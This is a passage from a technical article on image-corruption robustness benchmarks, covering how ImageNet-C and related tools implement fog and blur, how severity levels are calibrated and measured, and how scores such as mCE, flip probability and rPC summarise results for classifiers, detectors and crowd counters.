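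The fog pattern is stronger than the photograph. The scene's contribution can vary by $t\,m$ and the fog's by $(1-t)\,m$, and with $m=1$ the ratio of fog to scene is $d$. At level 5, the photograph's full range shrinks to 64 grey levels while the fog can vary by 191, so a model has to find a faint picture under a pattern with up to three times its contrast.

The routine's thin patches differ from those in real fog, which let more of the scene through. A low value of $F$ darkens the airlight but leaves the transmission as low as everywhere else, so the bright pixel above drops from 204 to 89 and the patch looks more like smoke in shadow than a gap in the fog.

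The random amounts are as likely to be negative as positive, so $F$ averages one half over many maps. The airlight is therefore mid-grey on average, whereas real daytime fog is usually nearly as bright as the sky. At level 5, a photograph with an average brightness of 0.7 ends up at about 0.55, and one with 0.3 ends up at 0.45. This fog darkens snow scenes and pictures of objects on white backgrounds.

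The brightest value $m$ also matters in dark pictures. If nothing in a night scene is brighter than 0.5, the transmission at level 5 is 0.5/3.5, or 14%. A single white pixel would raise $m$ to 1 and the transmission to 25%.

For small images, the code uses thinner and smoother fog:

| Severity level | Density and decay, 64-pixel images | Density and decay, 32-pixel images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 3 | 0.2, 3 |
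| 2 | 0.7, 3 | 0.5, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2.5 | 0.75, 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.5, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 5 | 2, 1.75 | 1.5, 1.75 |

Level 5 for a 32-pixel image has the same density as level 1 for a 224-pixel one.

### What decay means

The decay parameter sets how quickly the random amounts shrink as the diamond-square algorithm adds finer detail. A high value gives broad, smooth banks of fog, and a low value gives a rough, mottled pattern.

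The random amounts shrink faster than the parameter suggests. The code stores their size in a variable called `wibble` and divides it by the decay each time the spacing halves. But it draws a random number between −`wibble` and `wibble` and then multiplies it by `wibble` again. The amounts therefore shrink by the square of the decay:

| Decay | Where it occurs | Each halving divides the random amounts by | Size left at a spacing of 16 pixels |
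|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | LIBERO-Plus, weakest | 9 | 0.02% |
| 2.0 | ImageNet-C levels 1 and 2 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 1.7 | ImageNet-C level 3 | 2.9 | 1.4% |
| 1.5 | ImageNet-C level 4 | 2.3 | 3.9% |
| 1.4 | ImageNet-C level 5 | 2.0 | 6.8% |
| 1.3 | LIBERO-Plus, strongest | 1.7 | 12% |

The last column compares the amounts with those of the first round, where the spacing is 256 pixels.

According to the University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Plasma Fractal Notes*, a diamond-square map, also called a plasma fractal, looks natural when the random amounts are proportional to the spacing, so that they halve whenever the spacing does. Amounts of a fixed size produce noise at every scale, while amounts added only at large scales produce smooth undulation. By this standard, level 5 of ImageNet-C's fog has the most natural texture of the five levels, and levels 1 and 2 are too smooth.

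Rough fog is probably harder for a model than smooth fog of the same density. A gradual change in brightness across the picture hardly alters the edges of a cup, but patches about the size of the cup's handle can hide those edges or add false ones. This can be tested with ImageNet-C, where fog levels 3 and 4 have the same density and differ only in decay, so any extra mistakes at level 4 are due to its rougher pattern.

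### Fog in LIBERO-Plus

Fei and colleagues describe decay differently. In their parameter table, $\alpha$ is the density and $\beta$ is the decay, which they say controls "how quickly fog attenuates". They describe the strongest setting as "dense fog with slow decay". They kept the same range and wording in the version for CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference.

These values of $\beta$ make sense as ImageNet-C decay values, with smooth fog at the weak end and rough fog at the strong end. "Slow decay" then means that fine detail in the pattern fades slowly. The values cannot be attenuation coefficients, for which the physical model uses the same letter. As coefficients per metre, 3.0 would mean a visibility of 1 metre in the "light" fog and 1.3 would mean 2.3 metres in the "dense" fog, so the light fog would be thicker than the dense fog.

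The documentation of RoboVerse, a robot simulation platform with its own port of LIBERO-Plus, fits this reading. According to it, the benchmark adds fog and the other corruptions to the main camera's image after the simulator renders it, so the fog isn't part of the simulated scene. The random numbers have no fixed seed, so two runs of the same task can have different fog. If the benchmark also generates a new fog map for every frame, the patches jump about during a task, whereas real fog drifts.

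Fei and colleagues write that higher levels increase the fog's brightness. With the ImageNet-C routine, this would be true only for scenes darker than mid-grey on average. They also mention a loss of contrast and saturation, which would occur in every scene because the routine shrinks the differences between pixels and between colour channels by the same factor.

The fog in LIBERO-Plus is far too thick to be real fog over a tabletop. In the densest version of Foggy Cityscapes, an object 1 metre from the camera would keep 94% of its contrast. To match the LIBERO-Plus range at that distance, visibility in the room would have to be between 1.7 and 7.4 metres. Condensation on the lens is a more plausible cause and would also explain why near and far objects fade equally, though it would blur the picture as well. A simulator has the exact distance to every surface, so LIBERO-Plus could have used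 the physical formula without the repairs to distance data that Foggy Cityscapes needed.

### Simpler recipes

Albumentations' *AtmosphericFog* uses the physical formula with an invented depth map. It assigns depth by a pixel's position in the image, along a straight line, along a diagonal or outward from a point. It draws the fog density from a range of 1 to 3. If depth runs from 0 to 1, the furthest pixels keep 37% of their contrast at density 1 and 5% at density 3. A depth that increases towards the top of the picture is a fair guess for a road, but it would put a tall truck's roof further away than its wheels.

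In their driving study, Mammen and colleagues blend the image with a noise mask:

$$
\text{out}=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\cdot255\,M
$$

The mask $M$ runs from 0 to 1 and combines smooth noise at four scales. Each image gets a random opacity $\alpha$ between 0.4 and 0.8. The transmission is again the same across the whole image, while the airlight is patchy. The transmission equals $1-\alpha$, so it ranges from 20% to 60%. The opacity doesn't depend on the image's brightest pixel, so the fog is equally thick in day and night scenes.

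Fog with an opacity of 0.6 has the same transmission as ImageNet-C's level 1, and fog with an opacity of 0.75 has the same transmission as level 5. About half of the foggy images in the driving study therefore have thinner fog than level 1, and about one in eight has thicker fog than level 5.

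## What a severity level means

In ImageNet-C, a severity level is only a position in a list of settings. Level 3 means a disc radius of 6 pixels for defocus blur and a density of 2.5 for fog, two quantities with no common unit. Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledged in their 2018 preprint that different corruptions differ in difficulty.

### Three measures of image difference

To find out how strong a level is, researchers compare corrupted images with the clean originals. The simplest common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

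$$
\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}
$$

MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between matching pixels. A higher PSNR means a smaller difference. At 20 dB, the typical error is about 25 grey levels, and halving that error adds 6 dB.

In the first section, the box filter changed a row of three pixels in the street photograph from 150, 89, 61 to 147, 107, 66. The differences are 3, 18 and 5, so the MSE is (9 + 324 + 25)/3, or about 119, and the PSNR is 27.4 dB. Adding 18 to all three original pixels instead gives a higher MSE of 324 and a lower PSNR of 23.0 dB, even though the row keeps all its contrast.

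The structural similarity index (SSIM) treats such a change in brightness more leniently. It compares small windows of the two images:

$$
\text{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}
$$

The first factor compares the average brightness $\mu$ of the two windows. The second compares their contrast and pattern, using the variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. With the three pixels treated as one window, the blurred row scores 0.97 and the brightened row 0.99, the reverse of their order by PSNR.

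Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a trained neural network and measures how much the network's internal responses to them differ. The weights on those responses are tuned to people's judgements of which images look alike. A score of 0 means no difference, and a higher score means a larger difference.

### How strong the ImageNet-C levels are

Becker and colleagues measured all three on photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes for testing object detectors. For each corruption and each level, they compared every corrupted photograph with its original and averaged the results. They report SSIM as 1 − SSIM, so that a higher number means a stronger corruption. These are their values for the five corruptions, rounded:

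| Corruption | Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | PSNR (dB) | 23.8 | 21.8 | 20.2 | 19.1 | 18.5 |
| | 1 − SSIM | 0.017 | 0.027 | 0.038 | 0.048 | 0.055 |
| | LPIPS | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Defocus blur | PSNR (dB) | 24.6 | 23.6 | 22.2 | 21.4 | 20.7 |
| | 1 − SSIM | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| | LPIPS | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
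| Zoom blur | PSNR (dB) | 19.1 | 18.1 | 17.8 | 17.2 | 16.9 |
| | 1 − SSIM | 0.051 | 0.061 | 0.068 | 0.076 | 0.082 |
| | LPIPS | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Glass blur | PSNR (dB) | 23.5 | 23.7 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 20.8 |
| | 1 − SSIM | 0.014 | 0.012 | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| | LPIPS | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Fog | PSNR (dB) | 13.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 11.8 |
| | 1 − SSIM | 0.163 | 0.179 | 0.193 | 0.196 | 0.207 |
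| | LPIPS | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

At level 3, the PSNR corresponds to a typical error of about 20 grey levels for defocus blur and 62 for fog. By this measure, even the mildest fog changes a photograph more than the strongest level of any of the four blurs. By LPIPS, though, level 1 fog is milder than level 1 of every blur except motion blur. Fog changes the brightness of the whole picture but leaves many outlines in place.

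The steps between levels are uneven. The PSNR of motion blur falls by 2.0 dB from level 1 to level 2 but by 0.6 dB from level 4 to level 5. Fog levels 3 and 4, which have the same density, are 0.1 dB apart.

By PSNR and SSIM, glass blur even gets milder from level 1 to level 2 and from level 3 to level 4, while LPIPS rises throughout. The sideways shift described in the section on glass blur may explain this. The estimated shift and PSNR move in opposite directions at every step. PSNR compares pixels at the same position, so a small shift counts as a large error wherever the picture has fine detail.

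For zoom blur, LPIPS falls at levels 3 and 5 instead of rising with severity. The sharp, unzoomed image gets more weight at those levels, and its edges probably bring the picture closer to the original as measured by LPIPS, even though the streaks are longer.

Becker and colleagues say the measurements describe how strong each level is, not how many mistakes a model will make. The choice of measure also affects how distinct the levels look. *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications* (2025) found that PSNR barely separated the levels of any ImageNet-C corruption it covered except brightness. Scores from DreamSim, another learned measure, declined gradually for 10 of 12 corruption types, but plateaued for fog.

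### Two corruptions with the same name

Becker and colleagues also compared ImageNet-C's Gaussian blur with the one used to train ARNIQA, a model that rates image quality:

| Gaussian blur | Measure | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | PSNR (dB) | 27.5 | 24.3 | 22.9 | 21.9 | 20.8 |
| | LPIPS | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| ARNIQA | PSNR (dB) | 50.0 | 35.6 | 27.4 | 24.2 | 21.3 |
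| | LPIPS | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

The 50 dB is a ceiling used for unchanged images, so ARNIQA's level 1 does nothing. Its levels 3 and 4 are about as strong as ImageNet-C's levels 1 and 2. ARNIQA's scale is for image quality research, where researchers want steps that people can just tell apart, starting with barely visible damage, while ImageNet-C's is for stress-testing classifiers.

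Motion blur differs even more between ARNIQA and ImageNet-C. ARNIQA's strongest setting has a PSNR of 23.8 dB, the same as ImageNet-C's weakest, but its LPIPS falls between those of ImageNet-C's levels 2 and 3. Two implementations matched on one measure can therefore still differ widely on another.

The team's software library, imdeg, can place different implementations on a common scale. It measures the strength of each implementation's levels on a set of sample images, then applies the level closest to the strength a user requests. The match can be rough because there are only five levels, and if the requested strength is beyond the strongest level, imdeg applies that level.

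### The same parameters on a different image

Defocus blur at level 5 in ImageNet-C has a radius of 10 pixels, which is 4.5% of the width of an image 224 pixels wide and 0.5% of the width of one 1,920 pixels wide. The larger image would need a radius of 86 pixels to be blurred by the same proportion.

The strength of a blur also depends on whether it is applied before or after the image is resized. Many models shrink their input to a fixed size. If a tester blurs a 1,920-pixel photograph with a radius of 10 pixels and the model then shrinks it to 224 pixels, the radius shrinks to 1.2 pixels. If the tester blurs the photograph after resizing, the radius stays at 10 pixels. Both tests could appear in a paper as "defocus blur, level 5".

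The next table compares ImageNet-C's full-size settings with those for small images. It gives the range from level 1 to level 5 relative to image width, except for fog, where it gives the share of contrast that remains in a photograph with a fully white pixel. The glass blur figures use the estimates of total spread from the glass blur section.

| Corruption and quantity | 224 pixels | 64 pixels | 32 pixels |
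|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur, sigma | 1.3% to 6.7% | 1.6% to 4.7% | 3.1% to 7.8% |
| Defocus blur, radius | 1.3% to 4.5% | 0.8% to 4.7% | 0.9% to 4.7% |
| Zoom blur, largest displacement at the middle of an edge | 5% to 12% | 3% to 10% | 3% to 10% |
| Glass blur, total spread | 0.5% to 2.0% | 0.8% to 3.4% | 1.6% to 2.8% |
| Fog, remaining contrast | 40% to 25% | 71% to 33% | 83% to 40% |

At level 5, defocus blur scales almost exactly with image size, and zoom blur comes close. Glass blur is stronger relative to image size on small images. For 64-pixel images, its settings go from a sigma of 0.1, a delta of 1 and one pass at level 1 to a sigma of 0.9, a delta of 2 and two passes at level 5. For 32-pixel images, delta is 1 at every level, and sigma drops from 0.4 at level 3 to 0.25 at level 4 while the number of passes doubles.

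Loss of contrast doesn't depend on image size, so the thinner fog on small images is a milder test. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) reports PSNR measured on the released image files: 15.1 dB for level 5 fog on the 32-pixel CIFAR-10 images and 14.4 dB for level 1 fog on ImageNet. The strongest CIFAR-10 fog is therefore slightly milder than the weakest ImageNet fog by PSNR, but about as strong as ImageNet's level 3 by SSIM. Motion blur on CIFAR-10 has a PSNR of 22.7 dB at both levels 3 and 4, which use the same sigma.

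For motion blur and fog on full-size images, Zhang and colleagues' PSNR values are within 0.6 dB of those from COCO, although COCO photographs are typically about 640 pixels wide and ImageNet-C images 224. PSNR is therefore a poor guide to a blur's size relative to the objects in a picture. The SSIM values differ widely. For level 1 motion blur, 1 − SSIM is 0.27 in one study and 0.017 in the other, probably because the studies calculated SSIM with different settings. SSIM values from different papers aren't safe to compare without those settings.

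YAMLE applies the full-size settings to every image at least 65 pixels wide. A 65-pixel image at defocus level 5 gets a radius of 10 pixels, or 15% of its width, whereas a 64-pixel image gets a radius of 3. The code stops with an error for widths from 33 to 63 pixels.

Some newer benchmarks avoid fixed pixel sizes. *DISTRACT* (Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar, 2026), which tests models that follow objects through videos, sets the sigma of its Gaussian blur to between 0.4% and 6.4% of the frame's shorter side. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026), which tests models that count people in crowds, ties the length of motion blur to the typical distance between neighbouring heads. Its strongest setting is a quarter of that distance, or about 4 pixels in one dataset and 8 in another. Scaling blur to head spacing is better than scaling it to frame size if the aim is to make objects equally hard to see, because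 a distant crowd in a large photograph still consists of tiny heads, but it requires labels that show where the objects are.

### Ways of choosing the levels

Most benchmarks set severity levels by judgement. Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar picked settings that looked clearly different from one another at the videos' original resolution. *SwordBench* (2026) uses ImageNet-C but leaves out level 5 because the damage often hides the object. Judgement is quick and can rule out absurd images, but another team might choose different levels.

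*MNIST-C*, the test set of handwritten digits, set the strength of its corruptions by how models performed. It started with 31 corruptions and adjusted each one until networks made mistakes but the digit was still readable, as checked by eye. It kept 15 of them, each at a single strength. A simple network that read 99.2% of clean digits correctly read 94.0% with glass blur, 93.7% with motion blur and 91.7% with fog. This method guarantees that the test isn't too easy for the networks of the time, but it also ties the test to their particular weaknesses. A setting that was hard for them may be trivial for a later model, or the reverse.

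Zhang and colleagues chose severity levels by how much a corruption changed the image, before running any model. Besides four corruptions from ImageNet-C, they used six of their own, such as dead pixels and missing rows. They adjusted these on 500 images per dataset, aiming for a PSNR near 25 dB at level 1, and for 12 to 14 dB with an SSIM of 0.30 to 0.40 at level 5. On ImageNet, the final level 5 settings have similar PSNRs, from 11.4 to 12.8 dB, but their SSIMs range from 0.14 for scattered black and white pixels to 0.67 for a masked patch. Destroying a few regions can produce the same average error as spreading damage over the whole image. They therefore say that levels can be compared within a corruption type, but that the same level does not mean equal difficulty across types.

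Hasan and Peng set severity levels using physical controls such as exposure where these existed. For artificial rain and snow, they matched the brightness, contrast or colour saturation to photographs of real weather. They also reviewed sample images to make sure the labelled heads were still visible. They too do not claim that different corruptions at the same level are equally hard.

Another option is to do without levels. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, drew parameters at random from a continuous range. They then measured how much each image had changed with visual information fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how much of the original's visible information survives. The change is

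$$
\Delta_v=\max(0,\,1-\text{VIF})
$$

which runs from 0 for no visible loss to 1 for a complete loss. They fitted a curve of accuracy against $\Delta_v$ and took the area under it as the score, so every part of the range counts equally, however many images fall there.

They also divided the range into 40 equal bins and counted a bin as covered if it contained at least 20 images. ImageNet-C covered 54% of the range for defocus blur and 33% each for motion blur and glass blur. Their own test images covered 92%, 97% and 95%, respectively. The gaps in coverage can change which model looks better. Under Gaussian noise, where ImageNet-C has almost no mild images, one network beat a close variant on ImageNet-C but lost to it over the full range. The study didn't include fog or zoom blur, and VIF isn't suitable for corruptions that change an image's geometry.

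### Levels based on human recognition

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human accuracy to decide how severe the corruptions in a test should be. About 2,000 participants saw images for 200 milliseconds each and said whether they contained a car. For each corruption, the researchers sorted the images by $\Delta_v$ and looked for the point where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on clean images. Up to that point, a model should be as reliable as it is on clean images.

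For defocus blur, the threshold was 0.98, close to the end of the scale, so people could still recognise cars after the blur had removed nearly all the information that VIF measures. For frost, it was 0.84 on ImageNet photographs but 0.61 on the small CIFAR-10 images, so thresholds from one dataset can't simply be applied to another. Thresholds also depend on the task, since spotting a car is easier than choosing among 1,000 categories. If an experiment collects too few answers, a real drop in accuracy may go undetected, which makes the threshold too high.

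Shen and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 7,718 participants and 16 categories. For images with the same $\Delta_v$, people's accuracy declined in statistically indistinguishable ways under defocus, glass and Gaussian blur, so a common scale based on human recognition seems feasible for these three. Motion blur did not fit this pattern. Levels that are equally hard for people may also not be equally hard for a neural network.

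### What a test report should state

Becker and colleagues recommend naming the implementation and its severity settings, explaining how the images were selected and giving measured image differences. If a test applies several corruptions in a row, it should also state their order. The differences between implementations described so far suggest a more detailed list:

- The software and its version. Motion blur may or may not shift the picture, depending on the library.
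- The parameter values as well as the level, with their units.
- The image size at the moment of corruption.
- The point in the processing at which the corruption is applied, especially whether it comes before or after resizing and cropping.
- The random seed, and whether the random pattern changes between frames. Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar derive the seed for their noise from the video and frame number, so that every model and every severity level gets the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that they also had to fix a separate Python setting, the hash seed, to get the same masks in every run.
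- The file format and compression quality. The released ImageNet-C images are JPEG files, and JPEG compression can smooth away some of the grain in glass blur or add faint block edges to fog. A tester who corrupts images in memory skips that step.

An entry for one condition could read: "Defocus blur, ImageNet-C level 3 (disc radius 6 pixels, alias blur 0.5), imagecorruptions 1.1.2, applied to 224 × 224 images after resizing and cropping, no random component, not saved to disk."

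## Scores and results for image recognition models

Testing a classifier on ImageNet-C produces 75 error rates, one for each combination of corruption type and severity level. Hendrycks and Dietterich condense them into one number by comparing them with the error rates of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012.

### Corruption Error, worked through

Let $E_{s,c}^{f}$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity level $s$. The Corruption Error (CE) adds up the five levels and divides by AlexNet's total:

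$$
\text{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}
$$

AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. The mean Corruption Error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruption types. A second version subtracts each network's error on clean images first:

$$
\text{Relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{f}-E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}
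$$

The average of these 15 values is the relative mCE.

Take glass blur and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015. AlexNet gets 43.5% of clean images wrong and, averaged over the five levels, 82.6% of glass-blurred ones. ResNet-50 gets 23.9% and about 73.5% wrong. So

$$
\text{CE}=\frac{73.5}{82.6}=89\%,\qquad
\text{Relative CE}=\frac{73.5-23.9}{82.6-43.5}=\frac{49.6}{39.1}=127\%.
$$

ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet under glass blur, but the blur lowers its accuracy by 50 percentage points, compared with 39 for AlexNet. (The ratio of these two losses differs slightly from the published relative value of 126% because of rounding.) A model can therefore improve its mCE just by being more accurate on clean images, even if corruption lowers its accuracy by a larger amount.

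Over all 15 corruption types, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet-50. That conclusion depends on measuring robustness by the percentage points of accuracy lost, and ResNet-50 had more points to lose because its accuracy on clean images was 76.1%, compared with 56.5% for AlexNet. Under glass blur, AlexNet keeps 31% of its clean-image accuracy and ResNet-50 keeps 35%, so ResNet-50 is slightly more robust by this third measure.

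The 2019 results for the five corruptions are below. The error rates and the shares of accuracy kept are calculated from the published corruption errors (CEs) and AlexNet's published error rates.

| Corruption | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 relative CE | ResNet-50 error | Clean accuracy kept, ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy kept, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 75% | 97% | 62% | 51% | 32% |
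| Glass blur | 89% | 126% | 74% | 35% | 31% |
| Motion blur | 78% | 107% | 61% | 51% | 38% |
| Zoom blur | 80% | 110% | 64% | 48% | 36% |
| Fog | 66% | 79% | 54% | 60% | 32% |

### Why AlexNet, and what the division hides

Some corruptions are harder than others. AlexNet's average error is 56.5% for changes in brightness and 81.9% for fog. Dividing a model's error by AlexNet's error on the same corruption makes scores more comparable across corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline would work, even a hypothetical one that is always wrong, in which case the corruption error (CE) is the model's average error.

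ResNet-50's average error over the 15 corruption types is about 61%, so it classifies roughly 39% of the corrupted images correctly. Its mCE of 76.7% is not an error rate.

Dividing by AlexNet's error rate also changes which corruption looks worse. ResNet-50 has a higher CE for JPEG compression (77%) than for fog (66%), even though it misclassifies fewer of the compressed images (47%) than the foggy ones (54%). This happens because AlexNet made fewer errors on compressed images than on foggy ones. CE measures improvement over AlexNet, so it is a poor guide to how much damage a corruption does. This matters little for the five corruptions treated here, since AlexNet's error rates on them all lie between 78.6% and 82.6%.

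The choice of baseline also affects how much each corruption counts in the average. One percentage point of error on brightness changes the mCE 46% more than one point on glass blur, because the divisor for brightness is smaller. The difference is not justified by how often these conditions occur in camera images.

Models after AlexNet improved much more on fog than on glass blur. VGG-19, a network from 2014, had a CE of 75% for fog and 98% for glass blur, compared with AlexNet's 100% on both. ResNet-50 had a CE of 66% for fog and 89% for glass blur.

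Some networks of the period gained more robustness than their clean accuracy explains. DenseNet-121 has a clean error of 25.6%, slightly higher than ResNet-50's, but its mCE (73.4%) and relative mCE (92.8%) are lower. ResNeXt-101, a much larger network, has an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

### Flip probability

ImageNet-P, the companion set of short image sequences, measures how steady a classifier's answers are. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is

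$$
\text{FP}=\frac{\text{number of flips in all sequences}}{m\,(n-1)}
$$

A flip occurs when a classifier's prediction changes from one frame to the next, and a sequence of $n$ frames has $n-1$ such steps. If a classifier predicts cat, cat, dog, cat, cat, it flips twice in four steps, so its flip probability is 50%. For noise, the formula instead compares the prediction for each later frame with the prediction for the clean first frame. The flip rate is the classifier's flip probability divided by AlexNet's.

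Of the five corruptions, ImageNet-P contains only motion blur and zoom blur. ResNet-50's flip rate is 64% on motion blur and 72% on zoom blur, which correspond to flip probabilities of 6.0% and 4.3%. At these probabilities, the predicted class changes between one and two times on average in a 31-frame sequence.

The flip rate ignores the correct label, so a classifier that gives every frame the same label gets a perfect score. A model's accuracy can also improve while its predictions become less stable. On zoom blur, adding batch normalization, a rescaling step between layers, to VGG-19 lowered its corruption error (CE) from 90% to 86% but raised its flip rate from 84% to 86%.

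### Newer classifiers

The networks above are old, and their scores don't indicate how well today's best classifiers perform on these corruptions. Zhang and colleagues' results are more recent, but they used CLIP ViT-B/16, an image encoder that OpenAI released in 2021. They tested three concept bottleneck models, which score an image for thousands of human-readable concepts and then choose a category from those scores.

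At level 5, the accuracy of three models on ImageNet fell from 70–75% to 27–35%, averaged over ten corruption types that include motion blur and fog. On CUB, a set of 200 bird species, it fell from 75–78% to 16–29%. Gaussian noise lowered accuracy the most on both datasets. Fog lowered it the least for one model on CUB, but on ImageNet a masked patch had the smallest effect for all three models.

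Zhang and colleagues also measured how corruption changes CLIP's output, a list of 512 numbers for each image. At level 5, the lists for the clean and corrupted versions were still similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.72 (1 means the same direction), but the top-ranked concept changed in 82–91% of ImageNet images. A small shift in CLIP's output was enough to reorder thousands of closely spaced concept scores. A plain linear classifier on the same output did better than all three models, so part of the drop in performance comes from the concept layer.

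### Detection: people handling objects

A detector has to find objects as well as name them. The usual score is average precision, which is high when a model finds most of the objects and ranks correct detections above false ones. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, the makers of the imagecorruptions package, introduced relative performance under corruption (rPC) for detectors in 2019:

$$
\text{rPC}=\frac{1}{P_{\text{clean}}}\cdot\frac{1}{N_cN_s}\sum_{c}\sum_{s}P_{c,s}
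$$

Here $P_{c,s}$ is the score under corruption $c$ at level $s$, and $N_c$ and $N_s$ are the numbers of corruptions and levels. The result is the share of its clean score that the model keeps under corruption, and computing it does not require a reference network.

RoHOI, by Wen and colleagues, applies 20 corruptions at five levels to photographs of people doing things with objects. On V-COCO, one of its two datasets, a detection counts only if the model names the action and locates the object. These are the scores of two models, averaged over the levels:

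| Condition | CDN-L | SAMPL | Share of clean score kept by SAMPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65.9 | 71.1 | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 48.7 | 58.6 | 82% |
| Zoom blur | 22.5 | 30.5 | 43% |
| Motion blur | 15.4 | 26.6 | 37% |
| Defocus blur | 10.1 | 19.0 | 27% |
| Glass blur | 7.6 | 13.9 | 20% |

Wen and colleagues trained their own model, SAMPL, by hiding parts of people and objects. Its rPC over all 20 corruptions, which do not include fog, is 69%, compared with 57% for CDN-L. The five models with published scores for each corruption all do worst on glass, defocus and motion blur.

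Scores for defocus and Gaussian blur differ widely here, but each blur has its own severity scale, so the gap may reflect the strength of the blurs more than the shape of their kernels.

Wen and colleagues also propose a Composite Robustness Index. For each corruption, it multiplies the share of the clean score kept by $1/(\log(1+\sigma_c)+1)$, where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the scores across the five levels. I would be wary of this index because it penalises a model when its scores fall as a corruption gets stronger, as they should. It also depends on the units used. With natural logarithms, a standard deviation of 10 points gives a factor of 0.29, while the same standard deviation written as 0.10 gives 0.91. On V-COCO, one version of the model UPT averages 35.9 under corruption and QPIC averages 30.0, yet UPT gets the lower index, 0.15 against 0.19.

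### Camouflaged objects

Sayem (2026), in *COD10K-C*, tested models that outline camouflaged animals and other hidden objects. The benchmark applies eight corruptions at five levels to 2,026 photographs. Its main score, Dice, compares the predicted region $P$ with the true region $G$:

$$
\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|P\cap G|}{|P|+|G|}
$$

It is 1 for a perfect outline and 0 for no overlap.

| Model | Clean | Fog | Motion blur | Gaussian blur |
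|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINet-v2 | 0.734 | 0.730 | 0.549 | 0.580 |
| ZoomNet | 0.699 | 0.673 | 0.523 | 0.508 |
| PFNet | 0.681 | 0.653 | 0.530 | 0.484 |
| RobustCODLite | 0.685 | 0.675 | 0.614 | 0.583 |

Sayem reports that models keep 97% of their clean score under fog. In the table, the figure ranges from 96% for PFNet to 99% for SINet-v2. Under motion blur, the three models that weren't trained on corruptions keep only 75–78%, while RobustCODLite, which was, keeps 90%.

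The blurs are not especially strong. The motion blur is a horizontal line 3 to 11 pixels long, roughly from below ImageNet-C's level 1 to its level 2. At 11 pixels, SINet-v2's Dice score falls to 0.439.

### Counting crowds

CrowdCC, by Hasan and Peng, covers 26 models, 23 corruptions at three levels, and 2,432 test images from four datasets. It measures the mean absolute error, which is the average difference between the predicted and true number of people, and reports how much that error grows relative to clean images.

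Blur and haze are both near the top. Defocus that worsens with distance raised the error by 99% on average, the most of any corruption. Haze based on estimated depth came third with 84%, and motion blur seventh with about 56%. One dataset dominates these averages:

| Dataset | Average number of people per image | Defocus | Haze | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanghaiTech A | 433 | +22% | +39% | +17% |
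| ShanghaiTech B | 124 | +320% | +252% | +170% |
| UCF-QNRF | 719 | +29% | +28% | +19% |
| JHU-Crowd++ | 326 | +24% | +18% | +20% |

Without ShanghaiTech B, haze averages 28%, defocus 25% and motion blur 19%, so haze moves ahead of defocus. The percentages for ShanghaiTech B are large partly because the models' clean error there is small, typically about 8 people. But the absolute increases there are also large. The error of CSRNet, an older counting network, rose from 11 people to 50 under defocus and 55 under haze. On ShanghaiTech A, where the crowds are much larger, its error rose less, from 67 to 86 under defocus and 94 under haze.

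Hasan and Peng also calculate an mCE, using CSRNet instead of AlexNet as the baseline. STEERER-HRNet has the best mCE, 0.72, although its error typically grows by 22% under corruption. CCST's error typically grows by only 12%, but it starts higher, and its mCE is 0.80. mCE and relative mCE can conflict in the same way. Someone choosing a model for a blurry camera should normally care more about the final error than about the increase.

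For the four models that mark individual heads, corruption mainly increased the number of people missed. Recall, the share of real heads found, fell by 0.052 on average, while precision, the share of marked heads that are real, fell by 0.013.

### Questions about images

*CLEAR* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MMD-Bench, which applies 16 corruptions at three levels to the images in six existing question sets, with 8,394 questions per level. The corruptions include motion blur and lens blur but not fog, glass blur or zoom blur.

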